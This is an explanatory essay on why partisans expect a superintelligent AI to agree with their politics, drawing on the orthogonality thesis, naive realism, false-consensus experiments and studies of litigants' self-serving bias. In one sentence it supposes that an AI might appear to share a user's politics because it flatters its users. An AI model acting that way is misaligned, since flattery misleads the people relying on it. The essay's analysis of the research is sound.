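# Why people expect a highly intelligent AI to share their politics, and what this means for debates about AI alignment

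## The expectation of agreement and the ideas needed to examine it

The expectation of agreement is the belief that a highly intelligent machine would share one's own moral or political views. It usually concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than any human at almost every intellectual task. It is relevant to debates about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended aims and respect intended values. Psychologists have spent decades studying similar assumptions about strangers, judges and God, and philosophers have argued over whether the expectation of agreement could be true.

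Suppose one voter, Anna, wants higher taxes on large fortunes and another, Ben, wants lower ones. Each expects a superintelligence to settle the matter in their favor, because it will have read every study and will make no errors of reasoning. At most one of them can be right about the same machine, and both could easily be wrong. The machine might favor leaving taxes alone, or some scheme neither of them has heard of. It might conclude that the question has no answer until someone says what taxes are for, or it might have goals with no bearing on taxes at all. Two machines with different values could each back one of the voters, but then the machines' values, rather than their intelligence, would have decided the matter. If a country divides evenly on a yes-or-no question and everybody in it expects the machine's support, at least half the country is mistaken.

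Examples are easy to find. In *Manny's review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a Goodreads page about a book that argues against building superintelligence, Manny guessed that such a system would deactivate all nuclear weapons, set up a truly democratic world government and start repairing the planet's ecosystems. Manny added that conservatives might not like this at all. A conservative could write the same comment with the policies reversed. One comment is weak evidence of how common the expectation is, and researchers do not seem to have asked partisans directly whether a superintelligence would share their politics, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions.

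Writers on AI define superintelligence differently. The definition above requires a wide margin over humans, while Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, imagines a machine that would match or exceed any human, perhaps even all humans. In either case, intelligence means the ability to achieve goals across many situations, whatever those goals are. Some people are afraid because a machine's intelligence doesn't settle what its goals will be. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. People also disagree about whose values an aligned system should respect. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, takes the pluralist view that the goal is a fair balance among competing values, interests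 and groups, and that there is no single perfect answer, whereas Anna and Ben both assume there is one.

### Four claims in one

The expectation of agreement bundles together four claims:

1. Moral or political questions have correct answers.
2. More intelligence finds them.
3. Finding them changes what the system pursues.
4. The answers match one's own politics.

Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next. The first is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A moral realist may still doubt the second, perhaps because understanding why suffering is bad requires having suffered. The third conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On that view, a machine could know that cruelty is wrong in the way it knows the melting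 point of lead, and not act on that knowledge. The fourth is doubtful even if the first three are true, because the answers might match Ben's politics, or those of nobody now alive. A landowner in 1700 who accepted the first three claims would have had little reason to expect the answers to match the politics of 1700.

Call the claims A, B, C and D. The probability that all of them hold is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

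Suppose Anna assigns 80 percent to each of the four factors. Their product is about 41 percent, so she should think the conclusion is more likely false than true, even though she is fairly confident about each factor. With more cautious figures of 60, 70, 50 and 40 percent, the product falls to about 8 percent. To be 90 percent sure of the conclusion, she would need to assign about 97 percent to each factor.

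These numbers are only illustrations, and this kind of multiplication is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Each factor also assumes that the earlier claims are true, which should often raise it. For example, someone who grants that moral truths exist and that a machine can find them may think it quite likely that those truths would motivate the machine. The product also covers only one way a machine could come to agree with Anna. It might instead share her politics because its developers trained it to or because it flatters its users, without having discovered that she is right.

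Anna and Ben can agree on the first three factors, but at most one of them can be right about the last. With the guarded figures, the first three multiply to 21 percent, so an onlooker who accepts them can assign Anna's and Ben's expectations a combined probability of at most 21 percent. "One's own politics" also consists of many opinions. If Anna holds ten, is 80 percent sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 11 percent. Political opinions tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be higher, though it could not exceed 80 percent.

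### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Many political questions are factual, such as how much money a higher tax on fortunes would raise, how many rich people would move abroad to avoid it, and whether immigration lowers the wages of workers who left school early. Better evidence and reasoning help with these questions, and a machine with no moral values could answer them. Other political questions are moral, such as how much a government should care about foreigners compared with its own citizens, and how to weigh equality against the freedom to keep what one earns.

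In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a theorem about honest, rational agents who start from the same probabilities and revise them correctly as evidence comes in. If their opinions on a topic are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows, and so on, then the opinions must be equal. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by Aaronson, shows that two such agents can come close to agreement in a conversation of reasonable length. But these results apply only to beliefs, so two perfect reasoners could agree exactly on what a tax would do and still vote on opposite sides because they want different things. The results also depend on the agents starting from the same probabilities, which a partisan and a machine might not share.

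Most real disputes mix facts and values, and the factual disagreement may be smaller than the two sides suppose. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) describes a 1989 study of 52 student activists, some pro-choice and some pro-life. Some questions were about facts, such as the week at which a fetus becomes viable, or whether more women would die from illegal abortions if the courts restricted legal ones. Others were about how much sympathy the students felt for women in various circumstances. One measure compared the students' estimates of how common abortions were in less sympathetic cases, such as after a casual affair, and in more sympathetic ones, such as after rape. The two camps differed by 3.4 points on this measure, but pro-choice students expected a gap of 7.4 points and pro-life students expected 7.6. The sample was small, but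 the result suggests that the students overestimated how much they disagreed about the facts. Settling the facts would not end the moral disagreement, since two students who agree on the week of viability can still disagree about whether viability matters.

Even a stated value can include a factual judgment. *Aligned, but with whom?* (Koenfucius, 2026) cites a Gallup poll about the values Americans think their country most needs. In the poll, 46 percent of Republicans and 6 percent of Democrats chose patriotism, while 44 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans chose equality. A Republican might choose patriotism because they are devoted to it or because they believe the country has too little of it. A superintelligence could correct that belief, but it is much less clear what it could do about the devotion.

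The two kinds of dispute feel alike to the people having them. In You Are Not So Smart's *Transcript* of a podcast interview, the Stanford psychologist Lee Ross compared calling something an oak tree with calling someone a bigot. People agree about oaks because they have the same senses. Their judgments about who is a bigot depend far more on their own experience, yet calling someone a bigot feels just as much like stating a fact.

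### Naive realism

Ross called this outlook naive realism, a name philosophers also use for a theory of perception. In a 1996 chapter, *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*, he and the psychologist Andrew Ward broke it into three assumptions. Naive realists believe that they see issues and events objectively. They expect other reasonable people who have the same information to reach the same view. When somebody disagrees, they assume that person is ignorant of the facts, unable or unwilling to reason from them, or biased by ideology or self-interest.

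Naive realists attribute disagreement to a lack of information, poor reasoning or bias. A superintelligence has the information and the reasoning power by definition, and people can easily imagine it without a career, class or party to bias it. Naive realists can therefore only predict that it will agree with them. Their three explanations leave out the possibility that it knows the facts, reasons well and wants something else. Ross and Ward were writing about people, so extending their account to machines is an inference, though a small one.

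Ignorance is the most charitable of the three explanations for disagreement. In *Naiver Realism*, Gehlbach, Fletcher and Robinson (2023) quote the 1996 chapter on what should happen when a reasonable opponent has merely seen different evidence: "the sharing or pooling of information should lead us to reach agreement." They suspected that people also assume their own information is the better sample. For *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), they gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school with a failing water supply and asked whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and a neutral point. The rest read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. These readers rated their information just as adequate as the fully informed group did, and were slightly more confident in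 their recommendations.

Most people who read only the case for separation recommended it, and readers of that article thought, on average, that 65 percent of people would choose as they had. Among those who had read every argument, 45 percent chose separation. This is related to false consensus, in which people rate their own view as more common than its opponents rate it. Anna is in a similar position, because she cannot know which facts she is missing or how they would change her view. When some of the people who had read only one side saw the remaining arguments, their recommendations as a group came to roughly match those of the fully informed readers, although the researchers had predicted that they would keep their first answers. The dispute was invented and not tied to any political party, which probably made it easier for people to change their minds.

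When opponents have the facts and still disagree, people may conclude that they reason badly. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) asked 481 American liberals and conservatives how many people on each side fitted descriptions of unintelligence and immorality, on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). Opponents averaged 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality, compared with 2.75 and 2.46 for people's own side. Both liberals and conservatives rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral. Someone who thinks the other side is wrong mainly because it lacks intelligence has a reason to expect a highly intelligent AI to share their own views. But the result depends on how researchers ask the question. Hartman and colleagues note an earlier Pew survey in which 55 percent of Republicans called Democrats more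 immoral than the average American and only 36 percent called them more unintelligent, with a smaller gap in the same direction among Democrats.

People find bias far more readily in others than in themselves. *Are You a Naïve Realist?* (Nautilus, 2022) describes a study in which Ross and his colleagues had participants fill in questionnaires about issues such as abortion and capital punishment, then showed each of them a stranger's answers. Participants attributed the stranger's views to reason when the views resembled their own, and to bias when they didn't. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces part of this to introspection. People look inward for signs of bias, find only what seem to be sound reasons, and give other people's introspections much less credit. Education apparently doesn't correct this, since the studies in *Bias in bias recognition*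 found that people think prior beliefs sway others more than themselves, regardless of their education or age. People who already feel unbiased will therefore expect an unbiased AI to agree with them.

Some of this expectation is unavoidable, because believing something means expecting a perfectly reliable judge to confirm it. Ross used a similar idea in a trick on his students. He asked for their favorite color and horoscope sign, then announced that they were as liberal as they thought it reasonable to be. This was always true, because anyone who thought a more liberal position reasonable would already hold it. Likewise, if Ben is 70 percent sure that a tax cut would raise investment, he should be 70 percent sure that an infallible forecaster would say so. He would be wrong to feel certain of it. He would also be wrong to simply extend the inference to who deserves the money, because there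 it depends on the first three claims as well. Overconfidence of the first kind seems to be common. Ross told You Are Not So Smart that in 40 years of bringing together groups in conflict, he had never met anyone who wanted to see the other side in order to have their own mistakes corrected.

Naive realism can also lead people to exaggerate disagreement. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003), in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, asked Stanford students about a plan to admit more minority applicants. On a nine-point scale from liberal to conservative, the plan's supporters and opponents were 0.59 points apart, but they guessed that the gap was 3.73. Only 14 of the students were opponents, but Robinson and colleagues had found the same kind of exaggeration over abortion. People who expect a reasonable stranger to agree with them can also overestimate their distance from a known adversary. What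 they expect of an AI may therefore depend on whether they see it as a neutral reasoner or as the other side's product.

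## The sandwich-board experiment and the assumption that others agree

The best-known evidence that people expect strangers to agree with them comes from an experiment with sandwich boards, the paired advertising signs worn over the shoulders. Ross, Greene and House, in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to wear one around campus for half an hour and count the people who commented on it. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half the students and "Repent" for the rest. Students could refuse and still get credit for taking part. Each student privately accepted or refused, then estimated how many other students would accept.

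| Sign | Students who accepted | Acceptance rate estimated by those who accepted | Acceptance rate estimated by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

Both groups of students expected most people to choose as they had. The 48 who accepted thought that 62 percent would accept, and the 32 who refused thought that 67 percent would refuse.

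The students who wore the "Eat at Joe's" sign underestimated how many would accept, expecting 61 percent when 70 percent did. They still showed false consensus as Ross and colleagues defined it, because their estimate was higher than that of the students who refused. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would do the same, but probably thinks it less strange than the rest of us do. The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but comparing them doesn't show which is wrong.

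The effect is easy to reproduce. Ross and colleagues had also given students written stories, and *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated two of them. In one, a shopper praises a supermarket to a stranger, then learns that a film crew recorded the remarks and wants to use them in a commercial. Among 7,205 people, those who would sign a release allowing this expected 69 percent of others to sign, while those who would refuse expected 43 percent to sign. This 26-point gap was larger than the original gap of 18 points. Several other well-known findings tested in the same project did not replicate.

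The false consensus effect also appears in politics. *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform* (Simunovic, Dorfman and Katzir, 2024) reports a survey of 498 Israeli Jews in May 2023, four months after Israel's government proposed to curb the Supreme Court's powers. Supporters of the reform thought that 51 percent of Israelis supported it and 32 percent opposed it, while opponents thought that 31 percent supported it and 54 percent opposed it. The effect was stronger among people with extreme views. *A Replication Of Stern, West, And Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* (2021) describes a survey of 1,005 people in the United States in which liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated how much members of their own group agreed with one another, conservatives most of all. Professional contact with politics doesn't seem to eliminate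 the effect. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, cites research showing that lobbyists and journalists also project their own views onto the public.

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mostly know others like themselves, and they can imagine their own choice more easily than the alternative. They also fill in missing details. A student who pictures classmates jeering at the sign will refuse to wear it and expect others to refuse, while a student who pictures a disappointed experimenter will agree and expect others to agree. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this last explanation with experiments in which the effect was larger for questions that people could interpret in more ways. People can interpret questions about a superintelligence in many ways. Anna and Ben might both expect it to tax people fairly while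 imagining different taxes.

### Why one's own choice is evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that much of this reasoning was sound. In *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), he compares the students to two people who each draw one chip from a bag containing red and blue chips in unknown proportions. If one draws blue and the other draws red, they should give different estimates of the proportion of blue chips, even though they can't both be right. A student's own choice is likewise one draw from the population of Stanford students. If a single draw shouldn't change the estimate, then neither should the second or the third, and nobody could learn anything from even 100,000 draws.

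Suppose that either 80 percent or 20 percent of students would wear the sign, and that both possibilities are equally likely. A student who is willing to wear it should assign a probability of 80 percent to the first possibility, because a willing student is four times as likely to come from that population. Her estimate of the chance that the next student is willing should therefore rise from 50 percent to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent.

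Dawes's calculation allows for every possible share. Call the share of willing students θ, and suppose that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the share is θ, the chance that any one student is willing is also θ. After observing her own willingness, the student should therefore give more weight to high values of θ, in proportion to θ itself. The new probability density is 2θ, where the 2 makes the total probability equal 1. Her best estimate of the share is the average of θ under this density:

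∫₀¹ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3.

By the same reasoning, a student who refuses should estimate that one third of students would accept. In general, someone who has seen k out of n people accept should estimate the proportion who would accept as (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The estimates of two perfectly rational students who made opposite choices should therefore differ by 33 points. The Stanford students' estimates differed by slightly less, 29 points on average, although the gap was 40 points for "Repent" and only about 18 for "Eat at Joe's". The 33-point figure assumes a uniform prior, and a student who already has a good idea of how undergraduates react to odd requests should learn less from her own reaction.

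Assuming that others are like oneself can also make predictions more accurate. Dawes describes research in which Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered questions on a personality test. Guesses that matched the guesser's own answers were quite accurate, while the others were no better than chance.

### When better evidence is available

People can still give their own answer too much weight. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and how many adults would agree with each. For all 40, students who agreed gave higher estimates than students who disagreed. Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias, showed others the true figure after each estimate, and did both for a third group. The average gap between those who agreed and those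 who disagreed was about 13 points among students who got no help and 9 points among those who got both kinds, a reduction too small to be statistically reliable.

Krueger and Clement also found that students' errors tended to lean toward their own answers. Dawes doesn't accept this as proof of a bias, because estimates from a small sample normally err in the direction of the sample. If someone weighs five students who happen to be heavy, their estimate of the college's average weight will be too high, even though the method is fair. Krueger and Clement's data also partly support Dawes. Students' estimates tracked the true figures only weakly, and once the researchers statistically removed the influence of students' own answers, even that accuracy vanished.

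Their second experiment is harder to explain away. Ninety-seven students considered the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and each then saw the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random. When one person agrees and the other disagrees, the formula gives (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50 percent, no matter which of them agreed. But students who agreed and saw a stranger disagree estimated that 59 percent of people would agree, while those who disagreed and saw a stranger agree estimated 47 percent. Their own answer influenced their estimates more than twice as much as the stranger's did. They expected the stranger to overestimate how many people shared the stranger's view, yet didn't correct their own estimates. Dawes grants that giving oneself more weight than another person is a truly false consensus.

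In a third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich boards and learned that one, then three, then 20 Stanford students had all agreed to wear them. By then, their own preference should have had little effect on their estimates. Under the formula, a willing student should estimate that 95.7 percent would accept and an unwilling one 91.3 percent, a gap of about 4 points. Their actual estimates were 67 and 52 percent, a gap of 15 points, compared with 20 before they knew about anyone else. Some may have doubted that 20 strangers would all agree to something so embarrassing, which would justify low estimates but wouldn't explain why their own preference still mattered so much.

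Another 97 students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn. After they imagined drawing one blue chip, three quarters of them still guessed 50 percent, while the formula gives 67. So people tend to ignore a single chip when estimating what is in an urn, even though they use their own choice when estimating what others would choose. The students in 1977 therefore probably weren't doing anything like Dawes's calculation, although their estimates came close to its result.

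### Why the defense weakens for an AI

Dawes's argument depends on the predictor and the people in question coming from the same population. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, specifies that the traits that determine behavior must come from the same unknown distribution. In Vanberg's example, a tourist who finds an unfamiliar food appealing reasonably expects another tourist to like it too, because the two have similar tongues and perhaps similar upbringings. Anna has no comparable reason to think that a superintelligence acquired its opinions on taxes the way she acquired hers.

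Suppose she assigns probability s to the machine being like a random member of her own population, and otherwise treats its answer to a yes-or-no question as a coin toss. Her probability that it agrees with her should then be

s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/2 = 1/2 + s/6.

If s is 30 percent, the result is 55 percent, which is hardly a confident expectation. If s is zero, she can infer nothing from her own opinion. On questions with many possible answers, the starting point would be below one half.

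For some machines, s is probably above zero. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human opinions are some evidence about theirs. But this makes everybody's opinions relevant, including Ben's, and Anna already knows that millions of people disagree with her. Once she has seen a random sample of n other people, her own answer should change her estimate by only 1/(n + 3), which is about a tenth of a percentage point after a poll of 1,000 people. Yet after months of public argument, Israeli supporters and opponents of the judicial reform differed by almost 20 points in their estimates of its support.

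A person's own answer can even be evidence that others would answer differently. Dawes cites a study in which business students predicted how consumers would answer a survey. The students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers' answers, so students who relied on their own answers would have done worse than students who guessed at random. An AI's opinions could also be negatively related to its users' opinions, for instance if its developers trained it to avoid opinions that its users hold strongly.

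Krueger and Clement mention earlier research in which people overestimated how much the general population and their own sex agreed with them. They didn't overestimate agreement in groups they didn't belong to. Someone who sees a superintelligence as an alien might therefore not project their views onto it, whereas someone who sees it as a wiser human might. The sandwich-board experiment doesn't show which view is more common, and people's predictions about today's chatbots are only partial evidence of what they would expect from a superintelligence.

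### From explaining disagreement to expecting agreement

Anna could accept all of this and still expect the machine to agree with her, because she thinks she is right about taxes and that people who disagree have made a mistake. She bases her expectation on this explanation of the disagreement, not on treating herself as a sample of one.

People look for such causes even when little is at stake. After deciding about the sandwich board, each student in the 1977 experiment read short descriptions of two supposed participants, one who had accepted and one who had refused, and rated their personalities. Ross and colleagues added up how far the ratings on eight traits were from average. Among students who had refused, the total was 140 for the person who accepted and 107 for the person who refused. Among students who had accepted, the totals were about equal, at 120 and 125. Students who had refused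 thought that wearing the sign revealed more about a person's character than refusing did, perhaps because they thought it was rarer.

People often disagree because they are missing information and don't notice it. In the school-merger experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, about 88 percent of the people who read only the arguments for merging recommended a merger, compared with about 23 percent of those who read only the arguments against it. The researchers assigned the articles at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed much in intelligence. A reader who blamed the other group's recommendation on stupidity would have been mistaken.

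Readers still disagreed after seeing the arguments they had been missing. About two thirds of those who saw the other side's case kept their original recommendation, and their average confidence fell only from 71 to 67 out of 100. Even the people who had every argument from the start were almost evenly split. A superintelligence would have every argument too, but this doesn't tell us which side it would take.

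People may also rule out ignorance too quickly when explaining their political opponents' views. In *Political polarization*, Beattie and Beattie (2023) showed 201 American partisans recent stories from the television programs of Rachel Maddow, popular with Democrats, and Tucker Carlson, popular with Republicans. Each side overestimated how many of its opponents had heard its stories. If Ben assumes that Anna knows everything he knows, ignorance can't explain her views, and he is left with bias or poor reasoning. But it is less clear that this assumption makes people judge their opponents more harshly. In one of Beattie and Beattie's experiments, participants judged an opponent who didn't know the relevant facts more kindly only when they compared that opponent with an informed one.

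People often attribute political disagreement to poor reasoning. In all four studies by Hartman and colleagues, which covered 1,660 Americans in total, participants tended to rate their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral. One study used a representative national sample. In another, 360 North Carolina residents gave their ratings after learning how liberals and conservatives had voted on six amendments to the state's constitution. Hartman and colleagues link the pattern to research showing that people think others are good deep down, even members of groups they dislike. Someone who believes this will more readily blame a bad vote on confusion than on malice.

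This suggests an argument that many people probably find convincing, though these studies did not ask about AI:

1. My opponents hold their views because they lack intelligence.
2. A superintelligence does not lack intelligence.
3. So a superintelligence will not hold their views.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a view can have more than one cause. A student may fail an exam because of lack of sleep, but a well-rested student who never studied will fail it too. A machine could reach Ben's position on taxes without making any of the errors Anna attributes to him, because it gives more weight to growth than to equality.

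The first premise is also stronger than what Hartman and colleagues measured. Their six descriptions of unintelligence included "not smart" and "illogical", but also "don't appreciate facts" and "can't be reasoned with", which could describe a brilliant but stubborn person. The average rating in their first study was 4.44 out of 7, so people thought the descriptions fitted many of their opponents but far from all. If Anna can think of even one highly intelligent person who shares Ben's politics, she already knows that high intelligence doesn't rule out those politics.

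Even a valid version of the argument would not show that a superintelligence would share Anna's politics, because liberals and conservatives explain each other's views in much the same way. If both sides are right about each other, and intelligence corrects their errors, the superintelligence will agree with neither.

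## Litigants who expect a neutral judge to side with them

A lawsuit can test predictions like Anna's and Ben's, because a third party eventually gives an answer. In 1993, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock published an experiment based on a Texas road accident, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. No witness had seen the collision itself, the driver admitted to drinking earlier that day, and the motorcyclist may have entered the intersection carelessly. The researchers randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same file. They told the students that a judge had read it too and had decided what the driver should pay. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and named a settlement that would seem fair to a neutral third party.

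Eighty undergraduates and 80 law students took part. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', a gap almost half the actual award of $30,560. Their ideas of a fair settlement differed by $17,709. Pairs of students who were further apart took longer to settle and failed to settle more often. Stark and Milyavsky add that the "judge" was an expert in civil litigation, though other accounts describe a real judge. This makes little difference, because both groups had read the same file, so their average guesses should have been the same no matter who set the award.

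Dawes defended false consensus on the grounds that a student's willingness to wear a sandwich board is some evidence about other students. That defense doesn't work here, because being randomly assigned the role of plaintiff is no evidence about a judge.

The students played for small amounts of real money. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rules of a later version. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, so a $40,000 settlement cost the defendant $4. The pair had six five-minute rounds to reach a deal. After each of the first five rounds without one, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees, or 50 cents. If they never agreed, the judge's award took effect. A pair that settled immediately at the judge's figure would leave the plaintiff with $3.06 and the defendant with $6.94. If they never settled, legal fees would reduce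 those amounts to 56 cents and $4.44.

Students also earned a dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the award. The researchers didn't show the guesses to the other side, so students had no tactical reason to exaggerate.

In a standard economic model of lawsuits, two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined legal costs. In the first round, a pair could still save $50,000 in fees by settling, far more than the average gap between their guesses. Most pairs therefore had ample reason to settle, so optimism about the judge can't fully explain why some didn't. People may also reject an offer because they find it insulting. In the 1993 experiment, the gap between what two students considered fair predicted failure to settle even better than the gap between their guesses about the judge.

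### Learning one's role after reading the file

Wide gaps may accompany failed negotiations without causing them, because stubborn people might both make ambitious guesses and refuse to compromise. To address this, the same four researchers varied when students learned their roles in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Some students knew their side before they read the file. The others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file, guessed the award and named a fair settlement.

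*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014), a review of this research, reports that pairs who knew their roles from the start took longer to settle, and failed to settle more often, than pairs who learned their roles after reading the case. Stubborn students were equally likely to end up in either group, so stubbornness can't explain the difference. The students who learned their roles late also showed no bias in their guesses, but they had no side when they guessed, so only chance could have made the future plaintiffs guess higher than the future defendants. The difference in settlements is the main evidence that knowing one's side while reading makes agreement harder.

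The bias seems to arise from how people weigh what they read. After negotiating, students rated how important a judge would find each of 16 arguments, eight for each side. Plaintiffs' and defendants' ratings differed more when the students had known their roles from the start. In the 1993 experiment, students also remembered more of the arguments that favored their own side.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles before reading. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis that included the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. It seems safer to conclude that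 roles bias people's judgments than to estimate how many settlements this prevents.

More information can make the problem worse. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate under the threat of a costly strike. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favored that side, and strikes lasted longer when this bias was stronger. Giving the negotiators background information about the dispute increased the bias, presumably because each side had more material to interpret in its own favor. Naive realists would expect shared information to bring the sides closer. It did so in the school-merger experiment, but those readers had no stake in the answer.

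The range of possible awards also affects how much litigants disagree about what a judge will decide. Landeo describes an experiment in which a pedestrian who had fallen through a street vent sued the manufacturer for $1 million. Plaintiffs and defendants disagreed less about the judge's award when the law capped it at $250,000. In a follow-up with milder injuries, the judge awarded $325,000, so a cap of $1 million should have been irrelevant. Yet it widened the disagreement, apparently because both sides adjusted their guesses toward the cap in self-serving ways. No such limit applies to what people can imagine a superintelligence concluding about taxes.

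### What reduced the bias

Telling people about the bias didn't help. In one experiment, students read a description of it and took a short test of their understanding, but their guesses remained just as far apart. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) explain in *Creating Convergence* that the students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Arguing the other side's case didn't help either. Landeo reports that when students wrote an essay supporting their opponent before negotiating, the gap between the two sides grew slightly, if it changed at all, and they settled no more often than before.

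Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, whose negotiation results counted toward their grades. In half of the pairs, each student read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling, and then listed some weaknesses in their own. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. They also averaged about $13,500 in legal fees per pair, compared with about $27,300 for the others.

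Babcock and colleagues argue that people neglect evidence against themselves unless something makes them focus on it. This doesn't explain why the essay failed, since it also required students to think about the other side's arguments. Perhaps students can argue an opponent's case without believing it, but can't list a weakness in their own case without admitting that it is one. The exercise also included a warning about which way each side tends to err, so some students may simply have adjusted their guesses. But the warning can't be the whole explanation, because a description of the bias had no effect by itself.

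Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from 12 American law schools, making three main changes. They had the students act as lawyers for the two sides instead of as the parties, removed a sentence they considered too suggestive from the warning, and asked separately what the judge would award and what the student personally considered fair. They also raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation, making the award $45,840, and offered $50 or $100 gift cards for the ten best guesses.

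| Question | Gap without listing weaknesses | Gap after listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's award (Babcock and colleagues) | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Judge's award (Stark and Milyavsky) | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement (Stark and Milyavsky) | $16,351 | $15,684 |

A positive gap means that the plaintiff's side gave the higher figure. Among law students who had not listed the weaknesses in their own case, role had a modest effect on predictions of the award, and the gap of $8,172 could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). Among those who had listed weaknesses, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the two sides' views of what was fair were about $16,000 apart whether or not they had done the exercise. Thinking about the weaknesses in one's own case apparently improves predictions of what someone else will decide but doesn't change one's view of what is fair.

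The bias was stronger among students with a high need for closure, who prefer any definite answer to ambiguity. This trait is thought to be unrelated to general intelligence. Listing weaknesses seemed to help these students as much as the others.

### Law students and practicing lawyers

Stark and Milyavsky cite research in which a larger reward didn't remove the bias. Engel and Glöckner offered students 100 euros for accurately predicting the verdict in a simulated criminal case, but the students still favored the side they had played, prosecution or defense. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014), by Engel and Glöckner, also describes a study in which people investigated a case of university cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. They favored their side even when instructed to be fair and objective.

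Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found the same problem when people predicted the answer to a legal question. In groups of three, 391 law students held a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, with one as the government's lawyer, one as the defendant's and one as a justice. Afterward, 50 percent of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20 percent of the defendant's lawyers and 40 percent of the justices. Most students had learned their roles less than an hour earlier, but the gap was about the same in a class that had known for five days. Reminding some students to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

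So half of the government's lawyers expected their own side to lose. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Stark and Milyavsky's study predicted an award of about $51,500 in a case where their client wanted $150,000. The lawyers' roles shifted their predictions toward their own side but didn't make them expect total victory. People's politics might affect their predictions about a superintelligence in the same way. Conservatives might think it more likely than liberals do that a superintelligence would favor lower taxes, even if many conservatives expect it to disagree with them.

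Goodman-Delahunty, Loftus and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American attorneys to set a minimum goal for a case headed to trial and to estimate their chances of achieving it. Overall, the attorneys were overconfident, and those with more years of practice judged their chances no better than those with fewer. The researchers also tried to reduce this overconfidence, but Stark and Milyavsky report that they couldn't reproduce the earlier finding that listing a case's weaknesses helps. Lawyers with real clients may be more invested in their cases than students are. They also partly choose which cases to take, so this study can't separate the effect of having a side from the effect of choosing it.

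*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides commonly judged fair pay by salaries in similar districts, but each chose the districts that suited it, and this contributed to strikes. In the same way, Anna and Ben could agree to let an impartial machine decide but disagree about which facts it would consider relevant.

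### When the neutral party disagrees

Babcock and colleagues doubt that losing in court is a good cure for overconfidence, because a litigant who loses can blame an unfair judge.

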